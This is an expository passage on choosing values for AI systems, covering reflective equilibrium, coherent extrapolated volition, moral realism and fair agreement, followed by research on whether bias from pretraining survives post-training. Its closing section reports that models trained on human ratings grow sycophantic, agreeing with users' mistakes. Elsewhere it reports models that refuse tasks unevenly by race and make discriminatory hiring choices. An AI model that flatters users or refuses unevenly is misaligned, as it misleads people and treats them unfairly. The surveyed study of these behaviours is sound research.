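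Rawls accepted that even one person might reach different equilibria, depending on where she starts and how her thinking goes. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises two people who reach different equilibria to go back to where their reasoning diverged and ask whether either of them chose badly there. If neither did, he thinks both views may be justified. Reflective equilibrium can expose some biases that a person would disown, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will end up with the same values.

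### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an idealisation for the whole of humanity, carried out by a superintelligent AI. It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

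The AI would extrapolate each person's volition by working out what that person would want under four changes:

- If Fred knew more, he would ask for the other box.
- If he thought faster, he would find better ways to get what he wants, and the AI may take into account what he would conclude after another week of thought.
- If he were more the person he wishes he were, he would drop some of his desires. Fred plans to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to stop hating people. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan.
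- If he had "grown up farther together" with other people, their arguments and company would have influenced him, so the AI should not model him as if he had spent the time alone.

The AI then looks for agreement among the extrapolated people. A wish gains weight the more people agree on it and the more strongly they feel, and loses weight when others oppose it. A strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might offset a weak and confused one among 60%. Yudkowsky also has the AI track how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wishes are, how much they contradict each other, and how hard they would be to explain to the person today. A wish that does badly on these measures should carry less weight, especially as a reason to do something rather than to prevent it. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

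He meant this as a starting point. The AI would first find out which procedure people would prefer to this one, and that procedure could replace it entirely. He was still revising the details as he published them, and wrote that he might scrap the idea the following year.

The procedure would correct some prejudices and leave others. If the rater who marks down stories about female carpenters believes that women can't do the job, better information should change his scores. If he is ashamed of his reaction, the procedure should remove it because he wants to be a better person. But if he approves of his preference for men in the trades, and would still approve after learning everything relevant and talking it over for years, the preference is part of his volition, and only other people's wishes could outweigh it.

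Yudkowsky considers it a real possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to strip the other 20% of any say. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure, because he expects to get at least three in ten of the rights wrong and would be imposing his morality on everyone. At most, he would let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and switch the AI off. He also denies that the result would have moral authority, so in his view even a successful extrapolation would not prove a value correct.

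### Who decides what counts as an improvement

Both procedures have the advantage of letting people correct themselves by their own standards instead of a programmer's. But somebody still has to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive today and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. He acknowledges that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision, and that different starting points may lead to different results. A variant called parliamentarian CEV would give a lot of extra influence to anyone who wants to hurt others for its own sake, a flaw that went unnoticed for many years.

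Philosophers who criticise idealisation ask why we should consult a person who is informed and calm rather than one who is, say, informed and devout. If the reason is that calm people judge better, there is already a standard of good judgement that did not come from the procedure. If the reason is that the person herself prefers to consult her calm self, then her present self, with all its biases, has made the choice.

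There may also be many improved versions of the same person. If Ruth read moral philosophy for ten years and then nursed the sick for ten, she might end up with different priorities than if she had done these in the opposite order. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will end. If the hunter-gatherer had the scientist's education, he might lose interest in being chief. But that may be because he had become a different person, not because his ambition was a mistake.

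*On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines the theory that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would favour it after some process of idealisation. Carlsmith concludes that her hypothetical selves cannot tell her what to value unless she chooses to let them. Idealisation can still be useful. The developer's choice of process matters little when nearly every reasonable version would lead a person to drop a prejudice. But when the versions disagree, that choice determines what the system will count as bias.

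### Whether a capable mind would find the right values

Moral realists hold that some acts are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. On this view, slaveholders were mistaken, and people who turned against slavery learned something. If humans have found some moral truths, a more capable mind should be able to find more, as it might in mathematics. It could treat human opinions as evidence, some of it poor, and would not have to copy the prejudices of the people it learned from.

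A self-described moral realist, commenting on Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, proposes giving an AI extensive knowledge of what people consider right and wrong and letting it work out who is correct and how far. He worries that people will constrain AI systems too tightly. An agent that always maximises one fixed score can never revise that score, so if the programmers chose the wrong one, the agent would keep their error for good.

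Yudkowsky argues against expecting any argument to persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and when it accepts an argument, some part of it changes state. For any mind that accepts the argument, the laws of physics allow a nearly identical one with an extra mechanism that reverses this change as it happens, so that it rejects the same argument. Whether an argument persuades therefore depends on the mind as well as the argument.

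He compares this to probability. After drawing four red balls and one white one from a barrel, an observer who follows a standard rule puts the chance that the next ball is red at (4 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Another observer who started with a different belief about the barrel can apply the laws of probability just as faithfully and arrive at 2/7. A mind with no starting assumptions cannot draw any conclusions, so removing them doesn't produce an unbiased judge.

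A realist can accept all this. The barrel has definite contents even though no evidence would convince every possible observer of them, and moral truths could exist in the same way. But the argument does show that a correct morality could exist without every capable AI adopting it. An AI might even know what is right and have no motive to do it. In the comments, Yudkowsky asks what code would run when the AI judges which humans are correct, and where that code would come from. The realist replies that if people already understood the code, the AI would not be smarter than they are. The programmers may not need to understand the details, but they still have to give the AI some way of telling better moral reasoning from worse.

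The realist could claim only that minds trained on human writing will converge, even if stranger artificial minds would not. Convergence would then be weaker evidence of truth, because the models would all have learned from the same species. *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how values that humans share could depend on the way humans evolved. It suggests that empathy began with ancestors who needed to predict one another. Since their brains were alike, each could use its own brain as a model of someone else's, and imagining another's pain made them feel some of it. This would explain why people wince when someone else drops a rock on his toe. Intelligent aliens might instead have evolved to help relatives in exact proportion to shared genes, and never have felt kindness towards strangers.

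Accidents of culture also shaped human values. According to the supplement, Christian belief in the equal standing of souls played an important part in ending slavery, and it is doubtful that every course of history would have led to the idea of equal worth. History happened only once, so this is hard to test, and many Christians defended slavery. The account of empathy is also a guess, as the supplement states.

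Even if both accounts are right, they don't show that kindness is a mistake. People's ability to count also evolved, and that doesn't make arithmetic wrong. But the accounts do make agreement between cultures weaker evidence that a value is correct. A common ancestry could have given every culture the same error, which averaging across cultures would not remove. Agreement from a visitor with a different evolutionary history would be more independent evidence than agreement from another human culture, but a model trained on human text doesn't offer that independence.

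Although human values are contingent, people can still agree on a good deal. Lawmakers with opposite views on regulation could agree to restrict leaded petrol once it was clear that the lead damaged children's brains. *Human Values Are Contingent* also suggests that a large majority of people would choose not to let all life on Earth die, but that even perfect knowledge probably wouldn't settle every disagreement.

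### Fair agreement instead of one true standard

The philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks that searching for the true morality is the wrong way to choose values for AI. Even if someone found it, he argues, they could not convince everyone through evidence and reason, because thoughtful people differ about how to live. Building it into powerful machines would then impose it on those who disagreed. He asks instead which principles people with different values could fairly accept, and considers three ways to find them.

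One way to choose values for an AI is to look for an overlapping consensus, Rawls's term for agreement on principles that people hold for different reasons. Human rights are the obvious candidate. One person may support them because human life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering, and defenders have found grounds for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Most people accept a right not to suffer violence. Rights to goods and services would give an AI more guidance about what to do, but they have less support around the world.

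Another approach is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own position in society or their moral beliefs. Gabriel expects them to want safe systems and some human control, and perhaps to insist that AI benefit the worst off. The veil removes one source of social bias, because a manager who might turn out to be a woman has no reason to favour men. But people behind the veil still reason from general facts, so it would not remove the manager's false belief that women make poor engineers if the manager took that for a general fact.

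The remaining option is to combine people's actual views, by aggregating them or by voting. Suppose three communities each rank what a chatbot should put first when honesty, kindness and the user's freedom conflict:

| Community | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Honesty | Kindness | Freedom |
| B | Kindness | Freedom | Honesty |
| C | Freedom | Honesty | Kindness |

Even if three communities each rank their values consistently, their majority ranking can be circular. Two of the three might put honesty above kindness, two kindness above freedom, and two freedom above honesty, which leaves no value ranked first. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings can avoid every such defect while meeting a few mild conditions. Gabriel sees more promise in public debate followed by a vote, which can at least give the result legitimacy.

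None of these procedures is neutral, because they all assume that people are free and equal, which a defender of caste or male authority would reject. Gabriel accepts that some local practices are too oppressive for an AI to support, however popular they are, so his view includes a moral limit as well as a fair procedure. It does not guarantee correct values, since a fair vote in a prejudiced age could produce a prejudiced result, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. His proposal is most useful where people must live under one system and have no prospect of agreeing about ultimate values.

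### Learning from the community an AI serves

Where people don't have to share a system, each community could have its own. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) draws on Tan and colleagues to argue for AI systems that resemble tools made for a particular purpose, with norms negotiated by the people they affect. In a hospital, nurses may stress care for the whole patient while doctors stress accurate diagnosis, and a system that averaged their preferences could lose both. Bergman and colleagues (2024), whom Li cites, found that members of historically disadvantaged groups in the United States discussed rules for AI that differed from the developers' own. A system could also learn a group's norms more automatically by inferring them from the group's behaviour, as researchers have tried with White and Latino players.

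The local approach avoids treating the developer's culture as the human default, but a system that learns a community's values by observing it will learn its prejudices the same way. In a town where people look after elderly neighbours and take daughters out of school early, both customs are stable and widely accepted, and the data don't show which is a value and which is a bias. An assistant that learns both may encourage people to visit their elderly neighbours but also advise girls against going to university.

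Asking the sister may not help, because people with few opportunities often come to want less, as the economist Amartya Sen observed. She may say she is content, and a system trained on her answers would mistake her low expectations for her values. Other women in the town may object to the custom, and employers, parents and daughters would give different answers, so it is unclear who speaks for the community. The people with the most power usually leave the fullest records.

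A defender of local learning can reply that a community can criticise its own practices. If the townspeople also believe in treating their children fairly, they have their own reason to let daughters stay at school. This is a good reply, but it brings idealisation back on a smaller scale, because the system must learn what the townspeople would endorse on reflection rather than what they do. Li proposes that communities work out their norms through discussion, but concedes that this favours places that already have the institutions for it. Local learning also needs a wider rule for cases where an AI serves two communities at once, such as when a company in one town hires from the other.

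### What each view predicts for models trained on many cultures

If capable minds discover moral truths, models should agree more as they become more capable, even when each has learned from a different culture. A researcher could test this by training a model on each culture's texts and comparing the models' values at several levels of ability. Agreement among models trained on much the same web pages would prove little. Agreement on a value that few people in any of the cultures held would best support moral realism, especially if the models could give good reasons for that value.

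If human values depend on culture, changing the mix of cultures in a model's training data should change its answers, except where those cultures agree. Consistent answers on those matters would be evidence that humans share some values, but would not show that those values are correct.

Idealisation gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce convergence, because most text records what people think now, not what they would think on reflection. It predicts more agreement when a model works out what each group would conclude from the same accurate information, especially where the groups disagreed about facts. Where disagreement remains, Yudkowsky's version would have the system leave options open, whereas a model that averages its sources would still give an answer.

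In Gabriel's view, the way a mixed model settles disagreements needs a justification that training can't provide. If 70% of the text comes from a culture with 10% of the world's people, weighting every page equally gives that culture seven times the weight its population would give it. A larger dataset with the same proportions would be no fairer. A mixed model would probably also endorse fairness in every language but apply it differently from case to case.

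Supporters of local learning would expect one blended model to fit most communities worse than a model adapted to each. The adapted models should also reproduce more of each community's particular prejudices, unless someone has corrected for them. These effects are difficult to measure. Li reports that Khan and colleagues (2025) found survey-based measures of models' cultural values to be unreliable in several ways, including poor stability. A researcher who finds that a model's values have become more Japanese or more universal should therefore first check that the finding holds when the questions are reworded.

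## Whether inherited bias survives later training

A developer can aim for a universal standard of value or a local one, but either way she usually teaches it to a model that has already learned from trillions of words of human text. If the bias from that text sits in a removable layer, post-training can replace it. If it is part of what the model learned first, post-training may only change when it shows. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji suspects the latter. In an interview for Social Science Space, she objects that developers have separated what a machine has learned from what it will say, and she calls the result "LLM hypocrisy". (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.)

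Whether inherited bias survives later training affects what a developer should do about a biased model. If post-training can remove the bias, the developer can repeat that stage, which costs much less than repeating pretraining. Otherwise, the developer might need to train a new model on different text.

### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) investigated where models' cognitive biases come from by swapping the instruction-tuning data of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo is normally tuned on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant, and T5 on Flan, a collection of more than 1,000 language-processing tasks. The researchers trained each model on each dataset three times, using a different random seed each time. A seed fixes the random elements of training, such as the order of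 the examples, so the differences between seeds show how much of a result is due to chance.

They then measured 32 biases in each of the twelve resulting models by comparing answers to pairs of prompts. In the test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who must decide what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. One prompt asks only for the share, while the other first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The score is positive, up to 1, if mentioning 74% raises the answers. A score of 0 means no systematic difference, and a negative score means the answers moved the other way.

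A model's 32 scores can be treated as its position in a space with 32 dimensions, where models with similar biases lie close together. The researchers asked whether the models grouped better by pretraining or by instruction data, using a measure called the silhouette. For a single model, let a be its average distance to the others in its own group and b its average distance to those in the other group. Its silhouette is

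$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight groups that lie far apart. A score near 0 means that a model is about as close to the other group as to its own.

Grouping the models by pretraining gave a silhouette score of 0.104, and grouping them by instruction data gave 0.028, compared with 0.014 for random groups. All of these are small. Two models with the same pretraining were on average 1.18 apart and two with different pretraining 1.33 apart, so shared pretraining brought models about 11% closer together. Shared instruction data brought them about 4% closer. An algorithm that chose its own two groups scored no higher than 0.104, so the models do not form tight clusters. With scores on individual scenarios instead of averages, the silhouette scores were 0.066 for pretraining and 0.034 for instruction data, both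 higher than chance would explain. Pretraining influenced the pattern of biases more than instruction data did, but instruction data also had an effect.

Individual biases behaved quite differently, as these averages over three seeds show:

| Bias | OLMo with Tulu-2 | OLMo with Flan | T5 with Tulu-2 | T5 with Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias (valid arguments) | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
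| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

Belief bias is the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. It clearly depended on pretraining, since all six OLMo models scored below zero and all six T5 models scored above zero. On average, negativity bias, which gives bad news too much weight, depended on the instruction data. But chance also had a large effect, since the scores of the three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 ranged from −0.68 to 0.10.

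The framing effect also seems to follow pretraining, but this may be due to how the researchers trained the models. To save money, they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This might make pretraining look more important than it is. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. In the fully trained versions released by the original developers, the framing effect was 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5, a much smaller gap than the one in the table.

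As a check, Itzhak and colleagues examined six models that other groups had fully trained from Llama 2 and Mistral. Grouping the models by pretraining again scored higher (0.096) than grouping them by instruction data (0.014). This supports the main result, but six models are too few to confirm it statistically. They can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so random shuffling reproduces the true grouping one time in ten, and no score could have passed the researchers' 5% significance test.

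All four pretrained models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the swap covered only instruction tuning, not RLHF. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the effect attributed to pretraining may partly come from architecture. The experiment has a more basic limitation for social bias, because the models showed hardly any stereotyping on this test and so left almost no bias to trace.

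### Biases that appear only after tuning

Before instruction tuning, neither model showed much belief bias. OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After their original developers tuned them, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues attribute this to a latent bias, a tendency that pretraining leaves in the model and tuning brings out. Nobody has observed the latent bias directly, but it would explain why the same instruction data pushed the two models in opposite directions.

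*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), a study of hiring, raises the same question and at first seems to contradict theirs. It tested ten recent open models, each before and after post-training. Every prompt described a job vacancy and two applicants, and the model had to choose one to interview. The researchers kept one applicant's qualifications fixed while varying the name, to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation date, to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. They covered 76 occupations and ran each version 20 times, ten with each applicant listed first, because the order can affect a model's choice.

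After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely than before to call back older applicants, with eight of the ten models shifting in this direction. For the Olmo model, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, Bone and colleagues traced the shift to supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning. This stage also did the most to improve the model's ability to match applicants to the job by their qualifications.

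That improvement makes the result hard to interpret. A model that chooses almost at random treats old and young applicants equally because their profiles barely affect its choices. Once it learns to use the profiles, any association between age and ability can affect its choices too. The age bias may therefore have come from the tuning examples, or it may have been latent in the pretrained model until tuning taught the model to use it. Comparing a model before and after tuning can't separate these explanations, but swapping the tuning data, as Itzhak and colleagues did, could do so if the model shows the bias.

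Post-trained models agreed with one another far more than pretrained ones, mainly, the researchers think, because they recognised the same qualifications. As a result, the share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and the new share ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the applicant's combination of race, gender and age. Human employers vary widely in how much they discriminate, so a rejected applicant can try elsewhere, but that helps less if the next employer uses a model with the same bias.

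### Fair answers and biased associations

Post-training has changed how models answer direct questions about social groups. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard test containing questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer but that a prejudiced reader would be tempted to guess at. GPT-4 correctly replied that it lacked the information 98% of the time. In other tests, it wrote about different groups in a similar tone and treated them similarly in yes-or-no decisions.

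The researchers then adapted the word-sorting task of the Implicit Association Test. They gave a model a list of words and asked it to write one of two labels after each, without asking for any opinion. In one reply, GPT-4 gave the label "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences. The score adds the two stereotyped shares and subtracts one:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{5}{7} + \frac{5}{7} - 1 = 0.43$$

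If the labels were unrelated to the subjects, the score would average zero. A model that followed the stereotype every time would score 1.

Bai and colleagues tested eight models trained with RLHF, using over 33,000 prompts that covered 21 stereotypes of race, gender, religion and health. They found bias in the expected direction on 19 of the stereotypes, and larger models tended to show more bias. When GPT-4 had to write "black" or "white" after each of 16 words, it put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones.

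That last result probably overstates the bias, because "black" and "white" are also colours with a long history in phrases such as "black mood", and the list given to GPT-4 didn't indicate that they referred to people. The bias was smaller but still present when the labels were names of African origin, so the colour words can't account for all of it.

Psychologists also disagree about what the original test measures in people. Many once took a high score as a sign of a hidden personal attitude. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) describes a newer view, that the score reflects how often a person has met two ideas together, whatever she believes about them. This view fits language models well, since they learn from how often ideas appear together. On this view, the test shows that a model has learned that a stereotype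 exists, but not that the model will act on it.

Indirect tests can come closer to ordinary use. The Jerusalem Post reported in June 2026 on a study by Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman, who had GPT-4 Turbo write short biographies for 252 invented Americans with Jewish or non-Jewish names. After they removed any mention of religion, AI systems rated the characters with Jewish names as more competent and dominant but less warm and likable, which matches an old antisemitic stereotype. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral produced the same pattern. A filter for hostile language would have missed this bias, because no single biography needs to contain anything hostile.

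Post-training can also leave bias against a dialect in place. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Hofmann and colleagues gave models matching texts in African American English and Standard American English and asked what the writers were like. Some of the models described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. Given only text in African American English, they chose much more negative adjectives for the writers, matched them with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. Training with human feedback had improved the answers to direct questions without removing the prejudice against the dialect.

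This is what one would expect if post-training had taught the models how to talk about race but not how to treat the people concerned. However, the newest model in the study was GPT-4, which developers have since replaced several times, so the size of the effect may be quite different in current models.

### Counting the steps of reasoning

Many newer models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Psychologists measure how long a person takes to sort a word, and researchers can similarly count the tokens a reasoning model writes before sorting one. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) reports these counts for five models on ten versions of the association test.

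Each prompt gave the model a sorting rule, followed by a single word, such as "Steve". One rule fit the stereotype, with men under "career" and women under "family", and the other reversed it. Both rules are equally easy for anyone who just follows the instruction. In the researchers' illustration, a model uses 64 tokens to place Steve under "career" and 192 to place him under "family".

Four of the models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) generally wrote more when the instruction went against the stereotype. The effect was largest in o3-mini, which used 53% more tokens on average and showed a clear difference on nine of the ten tests. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller differences on eight of them.

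Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern on all six tests of race and gender, writing about 47 to 67 more tokens when the instruction fitted the stereotype. The abbreviation "IAT" appeared 1,672 times in its reasoning, and the task's connection with bias was a theme in about 88% of that reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the other models. Lee and Lai think safety training probably caused the reversal. Recognising the test doesn't fully explain it, because Claude mentioned the IAT almost three times as often when the instruction broke the stereotype, which is when it wrote less.

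The models also differed in when they refused to answer. Nearly all refusals occurred in the tests that paired European American and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Each version insults one of the groups, so an even-handed model should refuse both equally often. But 85% of o3-mini's refusals came when it was asked to pair European American names with unpleasant words, whereas 84% of Claude's came when it was asked to do this with African American names. The researchers left refusals out of their main comparison because refusals are longer than answers and would have distorted the counts. Including them made o3-mini's racial bias look stronger.

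The extra tokens indicate that the instruction conflicts with an association the model has learned, but they don't measure prejudice. All five models also wrote more when they had to put flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, and that association involves no prejudice against people. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mechanism in reasoning problems generally. A model forms a quick guess about the answer, and if its later reasoning contradicts the guess, it tends to reason longer than it needs to.

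Longer reasoning could even be a good sign. Suppose a model first guesses that a female carpenter is wrong for a job, then uses 200 tokens to check her record and recommends her. It has reasoned longer about her than it would about a man, but its decision is fair. The content of the reasoning matters more than its length. Reasoning can also make bias worse, according to *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Sometimes a model uses the stereotype as its main justification, and sometimes it adds irrelevant information that leads it to a biased answer.

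### Whether reasoning removes the bias

If reasoning can correct a biased first guess, models should score lower on association tests when they reason first. Apsel and Jones checked this with Bai and colleagues' word-labelling task on 15 stereotypes, running each one 50 times with and without reasoning. The average scores were:

| Model family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 0.413 | 0.130 |
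| Claude | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two-thirds in GPT and Claude and made no significant difference in Gemini and Llama. For Claude and Gemini, the researchers switched reasoning on and off within the same model. For GPT, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they asked it to think step by step.

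The reduction was greatest for well-known prejudices, such as the association of Black people with guilt or of women with family. It was negligible for words about skin tone or weight, perhaps because "dark" and "fat" have many uses unrelated to people.

A second experiment tested whether reasoning weakens learned associations in general. It used neutral words that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant ones. "Cause" often precedes words such as "damage", and "restore" often precedes words such as "peace". The models linked these neutral words with pleasant and unpleasant ones much as people do, and reasoning did not reduce the effect in any model. GPT and Claude apparently still relied on associations from text and had reduced only those that society disapproves of, which their developers had presumably trained them to avoid.

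This is good evidence that, at least in these models, post-training left learned associations in place and added something that keeps some of them out of the answer. The evidence is indirect because Apsel and Jones could not see inside the models, and they accept that reasoning might make the models less biased or might only lower their scores on this task. The distinction matters less if the correction is reliable. A person who notices a prejudiced first impression and always sets it aside treats others fairly, even though the impression keeps coming back. But she may fail to notice it when she is busy or when the cue is unfamiliar.

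Research on medical uses gives less reason for optimism. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found biased associations in all ten models tested, most strongly for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56). Step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce them. *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* (HospiMedica International, August 2026) described work at Flinders University in which two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes in common medical scenarios. Hospitals therefore can't assume that a model is fair because it reasons before answering.

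### From an association to an unfair decision

A stereotyped word list harms nobody directly, so researchers have also tested the decisions models make. Bai and colleagues matched each association in their study with a decision. In one, a model writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then says which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), includes an example in which a Black child and a white child enter a drawing competition, and the model decides which should draw "painful" and which "joyful". Although a single choice of this kind is hard to criticise, a consistent tendency over many choices is evidence of bias.

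On average, the models' decisions disadvantaged marginalised groups more than half the time, and the bias again appeared on 19 of the 21 stereotypes. GPT-4, for example, tended to recommend white candidates for executive posts and Black candidates for secretarial ones. The decisions were less biased than the associations. The models also refused a fifth of the decision tasks but none of the word lists, so post-training had made them somewhat more cautious when a task involved people.

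These tasks give a stereotype the best possible chance to affect the answer, because the model has to give the two people different roles and knows nothing relevant about either except what it has just made up. Real employers have applications to read, and when researchers asked models to evaluate job candidates, the results were often reversed. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that eight models rated female candidates moderately higher than male ones, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were tested in both studies. The same model can therefore favour white candidates on one test and disfavour them on another, possibly because post-training has overcorrected in recognisable situations.

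The direction of a model's bias can also vary between decisions about the same person. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models given identical résumés under male and female names were more likely to hire the woman and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. An audit of only hiring or only pay would have missed one of these biases.

Group averages can also hide unfairness. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) used data from a European freelance marketplace and found little discrimination against minorities on average. But signs of ability counted more for people with some combinations of characteristics than for others. Suppose a certificate raises one group's rating from 5 to 7 and another's from 5.5 to 6.5. If half of each group has the certificate, both groups average 6, but the second gets only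 half as much credit for it.

Some evidence suggests that associations carry over into decisions. Bai and colleagues report that their association scores predicted their decision scores better than measures based on word embeddings did, and Jia and colleagues found that stronger associations went with more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. In the first study, however, the researchers designed each decision to match an association, which makes a connection easier to find. An association score is a useful warning that can help an auditor decide where to look. To establish whether a hiring tool treats women fairly, an auditor must give it realistic applications and examine every decision it will make about the applicants, including pay.

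### Stereotypes that nobody taught the model

A model could also become biased after training. Researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago showed this in a simulated hiring exercise, adapted from a psychology study of how people form stereotypes. According to the newsletter post *AI Hiring Bias Is Worse Than We Thought*, they told ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to act as consultants filling 20 kinds of job, from doctor to janitor, with candidates from four fictional ethnic groups. The models were not told that members of every group were equally likely to succeed in any job. Over 40 rounds, they received the result of each hire.

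All the models began to sort the groups into different jobs. They can't have inherited these particular stereotypes, since the groups didn't exist outside the exercise. The stereotypes arose because some early hires failed by chance and the models then avoided hiring from those groups for the same jobs. Suppose every candidate has a 60% chance of succeeding as a doctor, and a model tries one candidate from each of the four groups. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If the model then stops hiring doctors from that candidate's group, it never gets the evidence that would correct its first impression.

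Telling a model partway through that it was being unfair did not change its behaviour. Rewarding it for exploring more widely did reduce the sorting, which makes sense because exploration supplies the missing evidence. In a follow-up, the models assigned members of ethnic groups to Canadian cities, and relied on ethnicity much less when they knew each person's age, education and work history. Irrelevant details such as hair colour did not reduce this reliance.

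Ryan Liu, one of the researchers, suggests that models generalise too readily from limited data because their training rewards them for finding patterns quickly, as in mathematics and programming. If so, training would have produced the tendency that leads models to form new stereotypes. People form stereotypes in a similar way, so models could also have inherited this tendency partly from human text.

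A developer who removed every inherited stereotype would not make a model permanently fair, because the model could still form new ones. The new stereotypes here existed only within a session, but they could last longer if someone later trained a model on the record of its decisions. They are also unusually easy to recognise as errors. Every group had the same chance of success by design, so nobody could defend the sorting as a reflection of real differences or as a local value. There is rarely such a clear standard for judging inherited stereotypes.

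### Experiments that could settle the dispute

The direct way to find out what pretraining contributes is to pretrain the same model on two different bodies of text and then give both versions identical post-training. Itzhak and colleagues considered this and rejected it as too expensive. It would cost less with a small model, and open projects such as OLMo already publish their training text and methods.

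For job stereotypes, researchers could train one model on the original text and another on a copy altered so that each occupation appears equally often with male and female words. If post-training removes inherited bias, the two models should then perform alike on every kind of test, including word lists, stories, dialect-like cues and job applications. If the bias survives post-training, they should give similar answers to direct questions, but the model trained on the original text should show more bias on the indirect tests. The researchers would need several seeds for each version, because some biases in the swapping experiment changed sign from one seed to the next. They would also need to repeat the experiment with larger models, since Bai and colleagues found stronger associations in those.

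In a cheaper experiment, researchers would take a finished model that passes bias tests, train it further on material unrelated to gender or race, such as chemistry problems, and then test it again. If the old stereotypes came back, post-training must have suppressed them without removing them. Their absence would strengthen the case for removal but not settle it, because an untested cue might still bring them out.

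To alter the text, the researchers must choose how often women should appear beside "carpenter", and more computing power would not settle that choice. They could make women appear as often as men, as often as women work as carpenters, or as often as women would work as carpenters if nobody had discouraged them. The first two targets need only counting, but the third requires a view about which of people's present choices result from bias.

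## Bias in human ratings, and attempts to remove it

After pretraining, developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly to correct biases it learned from the pretraining text. GPT-4's fair answers to direct questions about social groups suggest that this can work. But raters have biases too, and the training can make a model more biased than the people who rated its answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training mainly removes bias or adds it. It is also unclear whether anyone can correct the ratings without deciding which of them are mistaken.

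### How a slight preference becomes a habit

A sycophantic model agrees with its users even when they are wrong. If a user writes that she is flying to Sydney to see Australia's capital, the model recommends sights in Sydney without mentioning that the capital is Canberra. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's views, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out mathematically how training passes such a preference to a model and amplifies it.

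Suppose raters compare an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it, and pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time. The odds are 1.5 to 1, and under the Bradley-Terry model the gap between the two rewards is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r(\text{agree}) - r(\text{correct}) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$$

As in the nurse example, the language model then maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. If w is the penalty's weight, the best policy has

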